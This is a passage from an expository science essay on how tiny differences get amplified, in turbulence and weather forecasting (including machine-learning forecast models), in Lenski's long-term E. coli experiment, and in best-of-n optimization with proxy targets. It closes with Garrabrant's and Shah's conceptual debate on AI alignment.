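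These results come from a shell model, a simplified model that represents the sizes of a fluid's motions but not their positions or directions. Whether the full equations of fluid motion behave the same way is an open question. In real air, other small disturbances are usually much stronger than thermal noise, and Bandak and colleagues expect them to have the same large-scale effect.

### Unpredictable states, predictable statistics

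Their second result matters more for understanding which details decide an outcome. They looked at eddies of one size at one moment and plotted how often each speed occurred across the runs. As the Reynolds number rose from about 6 million to 100 million, the plots settled on a single curve. They got the same curve when they spread the noise over the shells differently. As with the push on Poincaré's dial, the noise determined the speed in each run but had no visible effect on how likely each speed was.

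The noise was still necessary, because without it every run gave the same answer. The differences it led to between runs were tens of thousands of times as large as any it could have produced directly.

As the Reynolds number goes to infinity, viscosity and thermal noise both vanish from the equations, leaving the Euler equations for an ideal fluid. Mathematicians have shown that these have many solutions from some rough starting states. The starting state then no longer determines a single future, and a vanishingly small disturbance is enough to select one, provided it vanishes slowly enough. Physicists call this spontaneous stochasticity. Bandak and colleagues put the threshold for the disturbance at roughly exp(−√Re), which for the boundary layer would be a number with more than 6,000 zeros after the decimal point. Thermal noise is far larger. Lorenz had seen much of this in 1969, when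 he called certain deterministic fluids "observationally indistinguishable from indeterministic systems".

In ordinary chaos, the statistics become independent of the starting state only as time goes to infinity. The ratios between the speeds of neighbouring shells in the shell model, however, reached their long-run distribution as soon as the disorder had passed.

### Estimates for real weather

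The familiar limit of two weeks did not come from Lorenz. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace it to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors in an early global model doubled every five days. Lorenz's 1969 model is a poor guide to the actual number, because it leaves out friction and the temperature contrasts that drive storms outside the tropics. Lorenz later acknowledged the problem. Vonich and Hakim also collect more recent estimates, most of them somewhat longer:

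| Method | Horizon |
|---|---|
| Extrapolation from an early global model (1966) | about 14 days |
| Present-day forecasts with starting errors cut to a tenth (2019) | about 15 days outside the tropics |
| Nearly identical runs of models that simulate storm clouds (2018–2020) | 17 days outside the tropics, over 20 within them |
| Averages over many forecasts (2015) | about 23 days |

These figures don't all measure the same thing. For example, averaging many forecasts removes random errors and so extends the forecast horizon, but it also loses detail.

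In physics-based models, a tiny disturbance first grows in thunderstorms and other rising air, then spreads outwards in waves, and finally grows along with weather systems thousands of kilometres across. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues note in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) that the weaker the disturbance, the faster its initial growth. Meteorologists often reserve the name "butterfly effect" for this faster growth of weaker disturbances, because it is absent from ordinary chaos, such as that in Lorenz's three equations.

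### Do machine-learning models miss the butterfly effect?

Neural networks trained on about 40 years of reconstructed past weather now match or beat the best physics-based models on many measures of accuracy, but they do not seem to reproduce the butterfly effect. In *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2023) started one network, Pangu-Weather, from very slightly different states and found that the differences grew only slowly. According to a summary from LMU Munich, the network would significantly overestimate how predictable the atmosphere is. In *Can AI-based weather prediction models simulate the butterfly effect?*, Selz and Craig (2026) tested more networks, and none reproduced the effect in a physically consistent way. In some, the differences grew fast at first, but only because of numerical noise.

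Those tests mostly used networks that give one forecast for each starting state. Chen and colleagues examined four networks that generate a range of forecasts, running each one 50 times from a single date in June 2021. In all four, the differences between forecasts moved towards larger scales, as they should. Chen and colleagues conclude that such networks do not reproduce the rapid early growth of small errors well, but at scales of about 400 km their evidence comes from one network, NeuralGCM. In the other three, the differences at that scale were already as large as they could get at the start, so they could not show fast growth.

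Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, attribute the missing butterfly effect to training data that leave out small and fast motions. They tested this on a simplified system with 8 slow variables, representing large-scale weather, and 256 fast ones. They trained 12 networks of identical design on records of varying completeness. A network trained only on the slow variables, sampled at long intervals, forecast them about seven times more accurately than one trained on the full record. Its errors also grew about eight times more slowly than errors in the true system, while the network trained on the full record showed butterfly-like error growth.

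On this account, a forecasting network is an effective theory in the same sense as the theory of the magnet. It has learned the average influence of small eddies on large ones without tracking the small eddies' errors. The same researchers trained networks to run weather backwards, and these remained useful for 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future. Friction and mixing should make that practically impossible, because small errors grow very rapidly when these processes run in reverse. The learned system must therefore be much smoother than the real one.

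Pangu-Weather comes in versions that step forward by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hour. With shorter steps, small differences grew faster, and the useful forecast shrank from 9.3 days to 2.0. Some of that loss may come from accumulated error, since the hourly version feeds its own output back in 24 times for each day it forecasts, and each pass can add an error. Hassanzadeh and colleagues do not claim that the hourly version shows the real butterfly effect. Its smallest scales end up with too much variation, and small differences do not necessarily grow fastest early on where it rains.

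The networks and the physics-based models behave much alike when starting differences are as large as today's measurement errors. The disagreement is about what would happen if measurements became far more accurate.

### Forecasts with hindsight

Vonich and Hakim suggest that the networks may represent the atmosphere correctly, and that small-scale errors may have only a weak influence on large-scale weather. For each of 732 starting times in 2020, they used the weather that followed to adjust the starting state of GraphCast, another forecasting network, little by little until its forecast fitted as well as possible. This cut the error at ten days by 86 per cent on average. In 61 forecasts run with more precise arithmetic, useful skill lasted 27.5 days and detectable skill lasted 33. They argue that no such starting states should exist if small-scale errors ruined every forecast by the third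 week.

Some evidence supports this. The adjustments were about as large as the usual uncertainty in the measured state. On average they strengthened the tropical overturning circulation, which balloon measurements suggest is too weak in the reconstructed weather. Each starting state also contains only 1.6 per cent as many numbers as the 32 days of weather it had to match, so that weather could not simply have been stored in it.

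But the starting states worked much less well in another network, Pangu-Weather. Four days ahead, they reduced its error by 21 per cent, compared with 62 per cent for GraphCast, which suggests that much of the adjustment made up for GraphCast's own faults. The inference also fails if the method can find good starting states for weather that could not have been predicted. One test would use two detailed simulations that start from the same large-scale state, differ only in tiny noise, and have entirely different weather by week four. If the method could find a good GraphCast starting state for each, it would have "predicted" two futures of the same present. Nobody has reported this test, and the real weather of 2020 can't provide it because it happened only once.

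Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, have since weakened their own case. They left the starting state alone and adjusted GraphCast's internal parameters for each forecast, which reduced the error over ten days by 76 per cent, compared with 79 per cent from adjusting the starting state. A close fit therefore can't show whether the error came from the starting state or the model. They then allowed changes to the starting state only if these also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast. The error reduction from changing the starting state alone fell from 79 to 31 per cent for GraphCast and rose from 14 to 21 per cent for Pangu-Weather. Vonich and Hakim are now uncertain whether their 30-day forecasts are evidence of a longer horizon.

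Even if they are, a forecaster without hindsight could hardly use them. The difference between nearly identical GraphCast forecasts doubles each day, which would multiply it about a billionfold over 30 days. The optimization needed 64-bit arithmetic to get much past two weeks. The better-supported limit for predicting the exact state of large-scale weather is still two weeks to somewhat over 20 days, and most of that support comes from physics-based models rather than from the atmosphere itself.

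### Weather and climate

Climate is the probability distribution of weather: how often a place gets frost, how much rain falls in a typical spring, how rare a given heatwave is. Nobody can say today whether it will rain in London on a particular afternoon next July, but we can safely predict that July will be warmer than January, because the tilt of the Earth's axis affects every possible July in the same way. Extra carbon dioxide also affects every possible future, as relativity affected every run of Laskar's simulations of the planets. A climate model can therefore get the order of sunny and wet days completely wrong and still correctly predict how their frequencies change.

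The shell model gives some reason to expect that turbulence has well-defined statistics even when its exact state cannot be predicted, but it does not show that the same is true of the whole climate. Oceans and ice sheets change over centuries or longer, and their present state affects the odds of different weather for decades.

Climate projections also depend on small eddies for a reason unrelated to the butterfly effect. If a model gets the average influence of small eddies or clouds slightly wrong, the error recurs every day of every run and does not average out. Bandak and colleagues expect that even models with a resolution of 1 km, far finer than most in use, will need random terms to represent the motions they miss. Hassanzadeh and colleagues are more worried about neural networks that imitate climate models, because researchers often train them on data averaged over about 100 km or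 a whole day. Climate projections must correctly predict the response to a change in outside conditions, but in simplified tests, networks given only some of a system's variables failed to reproduce that kind of response.

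## Bacteria over tens of thousands of generations: selection and single mutations

In turbulent air, a stray molecular motion can change which eddies form, but nobody could trace a particular eddy back to it. A mutation is much easier to trace. If one letter changes in a bacterium's DNA, both daughter cells inherit the change and pass it on when they divide, so a biologist can still read it a thousand generations later.

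The physicist Erwin Schrödinger discussed how strange this is in his 1944 book *What Is Life?* Most regularities in physics are averages over huge numbers of atoms. A quantity that depends on n independent atoms fluctuates by about one part in √n, so a law based on a thousand atoms should be off by about 3 per cent. Yet X-ray experiments suggested that a gene might contain only about a thousand atoms, and these few atoms govern whole organisms and pass unchanged from parent to child for centuries. Schrödinger proposed that chemical bonds hold the atoms of a gene in place, so the molecule keeps one arrangement until it receives enough energy at once to jump to another.

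Each position in DNA holds one of four letters, so the copy of a letter is either right or wrong, and slight errors don't accumulate as they do when someone cuts each piece of string to match the last. The bacterium *Escherichia coli* miscopies any given letter about once in 2 billion divisions. It has about 4.6 million letters, so roughly one new cell in 430 carries a new mutation.

Selection then acts as the amplifier. If mutants outgrow other cells by a fraction s per generation, the ratio of mutants to others grows by a factor of about e^(st) over t generations. This is the same exponential growth as in chaos, with s in place of the Lyapunov exponent. If s is 0.01, the descendants of one mutant among 5 million cells need about 1,500 generations to make up half the population. Unlike chaos, which amplifies a small difference in almost any direction, selection amplifies a mutation only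 if it helps the cell reproduce. Harmful mutations become exponentially rarer, and many mutations make no noticeable difference.

### The odds for a single mutation

A new mutation starts in one cell, and that cell may die for reasons unrelated to its genes. Geneticists say that a mutation reaches fixation when every member of the population carries it. In a simple haploid population (one copy of each gene per cell) with a constant size N, the chance that a new mutation reaches fixation is approximately

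P = (1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns)).

The formula follows from a short argument about p, the share of the population that carries the mutation.

1. Selection changes p by about sp(1 − p) per generation. Luck in who reproduces adds random changes with variance p(1 − p)/N.
2. Consider the quantity h = e^(−2Nsp). Selection lowers its average by 2Ns²p(1 − p)h per generation. The random changes raise it by exactly the same amount, because the graph of h curves upwards. The average of h therefore stays constant.
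3. At the start p is 1/N, so h is e^(−2s). In the end either everyone carries the mutation and h is e^(−2Ns), or nobody does and h is 1.
4. The averages at the start and the end must match, so e^(−2s) = P e^(−2Ns) + (1 − P). Solving for P gives the formula.

For a mutation with s = 0.01 in a large population, the denominator is almost exactly 1 and the numerator is 0.0198. The chance of fixation is therefore about 2 per cent, and about 98 out of 100 such mutations disappear by chance even though they are useful. For a neutral mutation, s approaches zero and the fraction approaches 2s/2Ns, or 1/N, because one of the N cells alive now will eventually be the ancestor of the whole population, and without selection each is equally likely to be that ancestor.

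The next table compares slightly helpful and slightly harmful mutations with a neutral one, for small s.

| Size of s, as a multiple of 1/N | Helpful: chance relative to neutral | Harmful: chance relative to neutral |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.00000004 |

Selection has little effect on fitness differences much smaller than 1/N, where N is the population size. In a population of 1,000, a mutation that improves growth by 0.01% does hardly better than one that reduces growth by the same amount. *Fruit of Preterition*, an essay on natural selection and agency, puts the threshold at |s|N = 1, where s is the fitness difference, and notes that larger populations average out more of the noise. A mutation whose effect is too small for selection to act on in a small population can therefore be decisive in a large one.

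### Twelve populations from one ancestor

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of *E. coli* from a single ancestor. They were identical except for a harmless marker that distinguished six from the other six. Every day, someone in his laboratory moves 1 per cent of each culture into fresh liquid containing a little glucose. The bacteria multiply a hundredfold, which takes 6.64 doublings, and stop when the glucose runs out at around 500 million cells. Every 500 generations the laboratory freezes a sample, which can be revived at any time.

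Blount (2011), in *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population*, lists what the twelve populations have in common. All adapted quickly at first and then more slowly. All came to grow faster on glucose, start growing sooner after each transfer and have larger cells, and all lost the ability to live on the sugar ribose. At least three genes mutated in every population, although most genes mutated in none. The position of the mutation within a gene almost always differed between populations.

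The similarity arises because mutations recur, even though any single one is unlikely to survive. With 500 million new cells a day and one error per letter in 2 billion divisions, any given letter changes somewhere in the population about once every four days. Chance eliminates most useful changes, but another soon follows. A population's adaptation is therefore more like the average over many spins of Poincaré's dial, where each mutation is one spin.

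The formula for fixation is only a rough guide here, because it considers one mutation at a time. In Lenski's flasks, several beneficial mutations often spread at once in different lineages. The bacteria don't exchange genes, so these lineages compete, and a good mutation can lose to a better one. As a result, the smallest fitness difference that selection can act on is larger than 1/N.

Selection made the populations similar only in traits that affected growth in the flask. After 2,000 generations, their improvement on maltose and lactose, sugars the flasks did not contain, varied about a hundred times as much between populations as their improvement on glucose.

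### The population that began to use citrate

The liquid in the flasks also contains citrate, with about twelve citrate molecules for every glucose molecule. Blount traces the citrate to a recipe from around 1950, whose inventor had found that it helped penicillin kill bacteria. Citrate would be a rich source of food, but *E. coli* can't take it in when oxygen is present. Microbiologists have long used this inability to identify the species. The bacterium has a gene for a suitable transporter, *citT*, but the gene is normally inactive when oxygen is present.

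On 25 January 2003, Tim Cooper, a member of the laboratory, noticed that one of the twelve cultures was unusually cloudy. Every earlier case had turned out to be contamination, so the laboratory discarded the culture and restarted the population from the sample frozen at generation 33,000. Three weeks later it was cloudy again. This time tests showed that the cells were *E. coli*, that they carried mutations found only in that population, and that they were growing on citrate.

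The frozen samples showed that the citrate users nearly failed to take over. Weak citrate users first appeared at generation 31,500, at about 0.5 per cent of the population. They made up 15 and then 19 per cent of the next two samples, but only 1.1 per cent at generation 33,000, probably because a competing lineage had acquired a useful mutation. Then the citrate users improved and took over, and the population grew several-fold. *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* (Minnich and Hovde, 2025) reports that no second case has arisen in another 20 years of the experiment.

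### The replay experiments

The citrate users might have needed only one extremely rare mutation, which could have occurred at any time, or they might have needed earlier mutations that made the last step possible. To find out which, Blount, Borland and Lenski revived bacteria from many points in the population's history and let them evolve again (*Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, 2008). Bacteria from every period should produce citrate users at the same low rate if one rare mutation was enough, but later bacteria should produce them more often if earlier mutations were necessary.

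| What they did | Number of cultures | Citrate users found | Generation of the revived bacteria that produced them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily transfers as in the original experiment, for about 3,700 generations | 72 | 4 | 30,500 to 32,500 |
| About 390 million cells on each citrate plate, for 59 days | 340 | 5 | 32,000 and 32,500 |
| 10 to 20 billion cells on each citrate plate, for 45 days | 2,800 | 8 | 20,000 to 32,000 |

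All 17 cases came from bacteria of generation 20,000 or later. If every generation had been equally capable, the probability of results this skewed towards late generations would have been 0.9 per cent in the first experiment, 0.07 per cent in the second and 8 per cent in the third. The third experiment was the largest but gave the weakest evidence, mainly because two of its eight cases came from generation 20,000. For the three experiments combined, the probability is below 0.01 per cent.

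The size of the effect is less certain. Among 8.4 trillion cells of the original ancestor, none began to use citrate, which puts the ancestor's rate below 3.6 × 10^−13 per cell per generation. A separate test of seven later clones that had already produced citrate users gave a rate of 6.6 × 10^−13, but that estimate rests on only two new cases, and the true rate could plausibly be anything from 0.8 to 24 × 10^−13. Mutations in an unrelated gene were equally common in both groups, so the later bacteria had not simply become worse at copying their DNA.

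The right history did not guarantee that a population would evolve the ability to use citrate. In the first experiment, 30 of the 72 populations started from generation 30,500 or later, and 26 of those 30 never used citrate.

### What the mutations did

In *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population* (2012), Blount, Barrick and colleagues sequenced 29 clones from different generations and found the mutation that first allowed cells to use citrate. A copying error had duplicated a stretch of 2,933 DNA letters that includes the gene *citT*. This put one copy of *citT* behind a different promoter (the piece of DNA that switches a gene on), one that works when oxygen is present.

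They inserted the new arrangement into a late clone that could not yet use citrate. The modified cells grew weakly on citrate, and only began more than 60 hours after the glucose ran out. In Lenski's experiment, cells are transferred every 24 hours, so the first citrate users can have gained very little from citrate. Still, the modified cells had a 1 per cent advantage over their unmodified parent, about the same as in the worked example. Most mutants with an advantage that small would have disappeared by chance.

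The effect also depended on the rest of the genome. Blount and colleagues put many copies of the new arrangement into the original ancestor and into one clone from each of the three lineages that had coexisted in the population. All four could then grow on citrate, but only the clone from the lineage that had produced the citrate users grew well. Geneticists call this kind of interaction epistasis. *Historical Contingency Causes Divergence in Adaptive Expression of the lac Operon* explains that if every mutation had the same effect regardless of the others, later mutations would not depend on earlier ones and history would not matter in this way.

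The exact form of the final mutation mattered much less. Blount and colleagues examined 19 citrate users from the replays, and all had mutations affecting *citT*. Eight had duplications like the original, all with different boundaries. In six, a mobile piece of DNA had inserted next to the gene and switched it on. Most of the others had larger rearrangements. A biologist could therefore omit most of this detail and still correctly say that the transporter gene came on in the presence of oxygen, in a cell that could benefit from it.

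The earlier mutations are harder to identify. A thesis, *Genetic and biochemical dissection of complex evolved traits in bacteria*, reports one in the gene *gltA* that increased the activity of an enzyme that makes citrate inside the cell. *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation* links the earlier mutations to acetate, a by-product that some cells release and others consume. Adapting to acetate seems to have changed the cells' metabolism so that taking in citrate, previously harmful, became slightly beneficial. In the formula, s moved from just below zero to just above it. In a population of millions, a change that small can determine whether selection eliminates a mutation or multiplies it.

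Strong growth on citrate needed further mutations. Blount and colleagues attributed the takeover to extra copies of the new *citT* arrangement, and doubted that a mutation affecting another transporter gene, *dctA*, was responsible. The thesis later found that increased activity of *dctA* greatly improved citrate use. The *gltA* mutation, which arose before the trait, became a handicap once cells used a lot of citrate.

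### Citrate use within weeks

In *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection*, Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016) reported obtaining 46 independent citrate-using mutants much faster than Lenski had. In some cases the first mutations took as few as 12 generations, and improvements followed within 100. Citrate was the only food in some cultures, while others also contained a little glucose or glycerol but were transferred once a week instead of once a day. The four mutants they sequenced had the same kinds of changes to *citT* as Lenski's, and bacteria without *citT* never became able to use citrate. Van Hofwegen and colleagues concluded that the long delay in Lenski's experiment was an artefact of its conditions. In their commentary *Reinterpreting Long-Term Evolution Experiments*, Roth and Maisnier-Patin (2016) also pointed to the difference between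 long periods of selection and daily transfers.

Blount and Lenski replied on Lenski's blog that year. They accepted the experimental results but disagreed with the interpretation.

Both sets of results can be right. A mutant that needs 60 hours to start growing on citrate can do so in a weekly cycle but not in a daily one. Six of the 46 mutants came from Lenski's original strain after 63 days, or about 60 generations. So under some conditions the ancestor could produce citrate users without 20,000 generations of preparation. This doesn't undermine the replay experiments, which compared early and late bacteria under the same conditions and found a difference.

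The 2016 data also suggest that genetic background matters, though the numbers are too small to be sure. In the cultures with as little citrate as Lenski's, the first mutants of K-12, another laboratory strain, appeared after 35 days, while all ten mutants of strain B, the type Lenski uses, took 63 days.

*Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) adds competition to the explanation. Early in the experiment, mutations that greatly improved growth on glucose were common, and a weak citrate user would have lost to lineages that carried them. Such mutations became rarer as the populations adapted. By generation 31,500, a lineage with a small advantage had a better chance of lasting until it improved, provided it had not lost the potential to use citrate in the meantime.

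### Gould and Conway Morris on replaying life's history

In his 1989 book *Wonderful Life*, the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding the history of life and letting it run again. He thought any replay would lead to a very different living world, because each step depends on a long chain of earlier ones. Another palaeontologist, Simon Conway Morris, argued instead that only a few designs work well, so natural selection keeps producing them: "the evolutionary routes are many, but the destinations are limited". Among his examples in *Evolution* (2010) is the rotating flagellum that microbes use to swim, which evolved separately in bacteria and archaea.

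Van Hofwegen and colleagues wrote that Lenski's twelve similar populations contradict Gould. Coauthors Minnich and Hovde have since explained that they were referring to Lenski's own early interpretation. Either way, the similarity is weaker evidence against Gould than it looks, because the populations shared an ancestor and a very simple environment. Blount points out that a shared history can restrict evolution to a few paths, so a proper test of Gould's claim has to vary the starting point.

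In *Contingency and chance erase necessity in the experimental evolution of ancestral proteins*, Xie, Pu and colleagues (2021) reconstructed ancient versions of proteins in the BCL-2 family, which helps control cell death in animals. They selected these proteins in the laboratory for changes in binding that had occurred during animal evolution, repeating the selection several times from each starting protein. Even repeats from the same protein often acquired different mutations, because several sets of mutations could produce the same change in binding. The more distantly related the starting proteins were, the fewer mutations they had in common, and the most distant ones shared virtually none. Selection was equally strong in every case, but earlier changes in each protein had altered which mutations would work.

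Part of the dispute comes from the word "contingent". *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion* notes that it can mean either an unlikely event or an event that depends on an earlier one and may be quite likely once that has happened. The study often found the second kind of contingency in starving bacteria, along with extreme similarity between populations. Blount et al. (2018), in *Contingency and determinism in evolution*, also attribute evolutionary outcomes to both history and selection.

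The evolution of citrate use in Lenski's experiment depended on earlier mutations and remained unlikely even after they had occurred. Subsequent evolution was more repeatable. *Genomic and phenotypic evolution of Escherichia coli* describes two sets of new populations that were founded from citrate users and acquired many of the same mutations over 2,500 generations.

Without knowing about any particular mutation, a biologist in 1988 could have predicted that all twelve populations would grow faster on glucose. Predicting the citrate users would have required knowing about a duplication in a single cell, that cell's other mutations, and the competitors its descendants would meet over the next 2,000 generations.

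## Picking the extreme of many options: a small shift in the target

Natural selection optimizes slowly, over many generations. A much simpler optimizer works in one step, by drawing n options at random, scoring each one and keeping the highest scorer. Its optimization power is n, so we can calculate how much a small change in its target matters.

Scott Garrabrant (2018), in *Optimization Amplifies*, used two examples of this kind to argue that optimization makes tiny probabilities and tiny errors large.

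### The largest of a million random numbers

Draw a number from a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The chance that it exceeds 4 is about 0.0032 per cent, or 1 in 31,600. (The post gives 0.006 per cent, which is the chance of landing more than 4 away from zero in either direction.) Now draw a million numbers and keep the largest. It falls short of 4 only if all million do, and the chance of that is

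(1 − 0.0000317)^1,000,000 ≈ e^(−31.7) ≈ 2 × 10^−14.

About 22,000 draws are enough for even odds. The search makes a rare event almost certain without changing the odds for any single number.

The largest value grows slowly as the number of options increases. For L draws from a standard normal distribution, it grows roughly as √(2 ln L), so doubling it requires raising the number of draws to about the fourth power. The largest of a million draws is typically about 4.8.

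In *The Random Analyst*, Biau (2026) applied the same mathematics to researchers who try many analyses of their data and report the largest estimate. One example has 2,981 candidate analyses, each correct on average but with a standard deviation of 0.1. The reported estimate is then about 0.354 too high on average. Repeating the whole procedure on new data gives nearly the same result, because the largest estimate has a standard deviation of only 0.033, about a third of a single analysis's. Yet the chance that the same analysis produces the largest estimate both times is 1 in 2,981.

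### Furthest from 0.499, or furthest from 0.501

Garrabrant's other example involves an error in the target. Two optimizers choose from the same n numbers, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. One keeps the number furthest from 0.499, and the other keeps the number furthest from 0.501. Both targets round to 0.50 at two decimal places, so the difference between them is microscopic at that level of precision.

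The odds for the 0.499 optimizer follow from a symmetry:

1. The interval from 0 to 0.998 has its midpoint at 0.499. Any number above 0.998 is further from 0.499 than anything inside that interval.
2. If at least one of the n numbers is above 0.998, the optimizer therefore keeps the largest number on the list.
3. The chance that no number is above 0.998 is 0.998ⁿ. All the numbers then lie in the symmetric interval, and the furthest one is equally likely to be on the high side or the low side.
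4. So the optimizer ends up on the high side with probability

1 − ½ × 0.998ⁿ ≈ 1 − ½e^(−0.002n).

By symmetry, the 0.501 optimizer ends up on the low side with the same probability. When both choose from the same list, they disagree with probability 1 − 0.998ⁿ.

| Numbers compared | Furthest from 0.499 is on the high side | Furthest from 0.501 is on the high side | The two optimizers keep different numbers from the same list |
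|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51.0% | 49.0% | 2.0% |
| 100 | 59.1% | 40.9% | 18.1% |
| 1,000 | 93.2% | 6.8% | 86.5% |
| 10,000 | all but 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion | all but 2 in a billion |

A forecaster who knows the target only to two decimal places, as 0.50, predicts even odds. That forecast is almost right when there are ten numbers. When there are ten thousand, the forecaster can still do no better, but someone who knows the third decimal place can be practically certain of the result.

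For two targets a distance d apart, placed evenly on either side of 0.5, the probability is 1 − ½(1 − d)ⁿ, or about 1 − ½e^(−dn). The difference between the targets starts to decide the outcome once the optimizer compares about 1/d options. At exactly 1/d the odds are 82 to 18, and at three times that number they are better than 97 to 3. This happens because the most extreme number at each end typically lies about 1/n from that end. The scores of these two numbers therefore differ by about 1/n, and a shift in the target matters once it is larger than this gap. Natural selection has a similar limit, although the noise there comes from luck in who reproduces. Fitness differences far below 1/N have little effect in a population of N.

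While dn is small, the edge over even odds is about dn/2, so it grows in proportion to the number of options. Specifying the target ten times more precisely makes it safe to compare ten times as many options. An optimizer that sets k yes-or-no switches chooses among 2^k combinations, so each extra switch doubles the edge, much as errors double over time in chaos. If every combination gave an independent uniform number, a difference of 0.002 would start to matter at 9 switches, and a difference of one part in a trillion at 40.

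### When the shift changes nothing

The example works because the target sits almost exactly halfway between two opposite extremes. If the target moves from 0.3 to 0.302 instead, the number furthest from it is near 1 in both cases. With 100 numbers, both optimizers keep the largest one unless every number is below 0.604, which has a probability of about 10^−22. With more numbers, the optimizers are even more likely to agree. In a very large search, a shift of 0.002 matters only if it moves the target past 0.5, which happens about once in 500 cases for a target placed at random.

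The 1/d rule also depends on the hard limits at 0 and 1. Suppose the options are normal draws instead, and the targets are −0.001 and +0.001. In the case Biau treats, where the target is exactly in the middle, the most extreme number is equally likely to be positive or negative, however many options there are. Shifting the target slightly to one side barely changes this. Among a million normal draws, the largest and the most negative usually differ in size by a few tenths. A target at −0.001 gives the positive one an advantage of only 0.002 in distance, which raises its chance of being picked from 50 to about 50.2 per cent. Raising that chance to 73 per cent would take roughly e^125,000 options, a number with over 54,000 digits, whereas with uniform numbers 500 options are enough to raise it above 73 per cent.

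How often a small error changes the winner depends on the upper tail of the distribution. Uniform numbers are as crowded near their upper limit as anywhere else, so a long list has many near-ties at the top. Normal draws become sparser toward the top, and the largest of a million leads the runner-up by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average. An error of up to 0.002 in each normal score would change the winner at most about 2 per cent of the time.

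Biau's results for weakly related quantities follow the same slow law. If an optimizer picks the highest of L scores, and the scores have a small correlation ρ with some other quantity, that quantity shifts by about ρ√(2 ln L) standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.01 and a million options, the shift is about 0.05 standard deviations. A large enough search can amplify a correlation arbitrarily close to zero, but Biau lists this "extreme growth requirement" as a limitation of the model. Tails also matter when the error is in the measure itself. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that long-tailed errors are the ones that favour harm to the real goal.

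### What a wrong choice costs

Ending up at 0 instead of 1 is only slightly worse when the target is 0.499. Zero is 0.499 away from the target and 1 is 0.501 away, so the scores differ by 0.4 per cent, although the outcomes are very far apart.

In general, if two targets never differ by more than d in the score they give any option, the winner under the first scores at most 2d below the best option when both are scored by the second. This is because the first target can overrate its winner by up to d and underrate the other option by up to d, relative to the second. A small change in the target can therefore reverse a choice only between options that were nearly tied. The reversal is a large loss only for someone who cares about a difference between 0 and 1 that the target leaves out.

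The argument holds only if the two targets are close for every option, including the strange ones that only a large search would find. A proxy that agrees with the intended target on familiar outcomes may still be far from it on unfamiliar ones, which is the main difficulty with reward functions.

With a single smooth peak, the choice itself doesn't jump either. Suppose the score is −(x − 0.499)², so the best option is the number nearest to 0.499, but the optimizer uses 0.501 by mistake. The average loss is

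0.002² + 1/(2(n + 1)(n + 2)),

where the last term comes from the gaps between the available numbers. With 10 numbers the loss is about 0.004, nearly all of it due to the small choice of options. With 1,000 it is 0.0000045. Adding more brings it down towards 0.000004, where it stays. More optimization helps until only the error in the target is left, and it never amplifies that error. Halving the error cuts the remaining loss to a quarter.

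Most real searches have more than one peak. *Chaos, concentration, and multiple valleys* (Chatterjee, 2008) studies how often the best option changes when the options' scores are random, normally distributed and possibly correlated. In one example, every point on a grid has a random number, and a path of n points can only go up or to the right. The best path has the highest total. Mixing a little fresh noise into every number produces a new best path that shares only a small fraction of its points with the old one. The old path still scores almost as well as the new one because the noise is weak.

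Chatterjee proved that the winner is fragile in this way exactly when the best score varies much less from one random landscape to the next than a single option's score does. Biau's example fits this pattern, since the winning estimate was stable even though the winning analysis wasn't. Chatterjee also found the pattern in a standard model of fitness in evolutionary biology. But for the paths, he proved only that the shared fraction is at most some constant divided by √(ln n), which is only about 7.4 even for a path with as many points as there are atoms in 12 grams of carbon. He therefore says the result establishes chaos only "in principle".

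### Garrabrant's conclusion and Shah's reply

Garrabrant wanted to explain why AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue what people intend, needs mathematicians as well as scientists. He began with the number 82,000, which consists entirely of 0s and 1s when written in base 2, 3, 4 or 5. Nobody has proved whether any number above 1 does the same in every base from 2 to 6. A scientist would bet heavily that none does, because the digits look random and nobody has found an example among numbers of up to 2,000 digits.

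Garrabrant would take that bet too. He thinks this kind of scientific confidence is good enough for dealing with an asteroid or a plague, but not a powerful optimizer, which may turn a 0.01 per cent chance into a near certainty. One reader thought the number puzzle worked against him, since searching harder cannot bring a number into existence. Likewise, an optimizer can find an extreme option only if one exists.

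Garrabrant wanted the kind of understanding of AI systems that engineers have of steam engines and rockets, rather than certainty that a system is safe, which he called "an impossibly high standard". But his own example contradicts his claim that any optimization at all drastically changes small probabilities and errors. With ten numbers, the difference between 0.499 and 0.501 changes the probability by only two percentage points, and he says in the same post that weak optimization might not change the result much.

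Rohin Shah, a doctoral student at Berkeley who summarized alignment research in a newsletter, accepted that the argument holds for an AI system vastly smarter than people. But he pointed out that people often optimize against one another and still keep one another in check fairly well, without a deep understanding of how people work. He suggested that this might continue, one step at a time, as AI systems become more powerful, though he said he was confused about the question.

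Another reader replied that securing software against human attackers already takes the same kind of care, though failures there do less damage. Shah agreed, but he still doubted that the AI systems people deploy would look like a single agent optimizing for particular preferences. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, an August 2019 interview, he gave an "extremely rough" 90 per cent chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by optimizing against people, even without extra work by those most concerned about the long-term future. He expected AI to develop gradually enough for people to correct problems along the way.

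Garrabrant's examples can't settle this disagreement, because each contains one search and nobody who can respond to its result. Suppose someone wanted a number near 1 and the optimizer returned one near 0. If they could run it again, they could lower the target a little, so they wouldn't need to know the third decimal place in advance. They would have to get that decimal place right beforehand if the first result were irreversible.

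## Reward functions that are almost right

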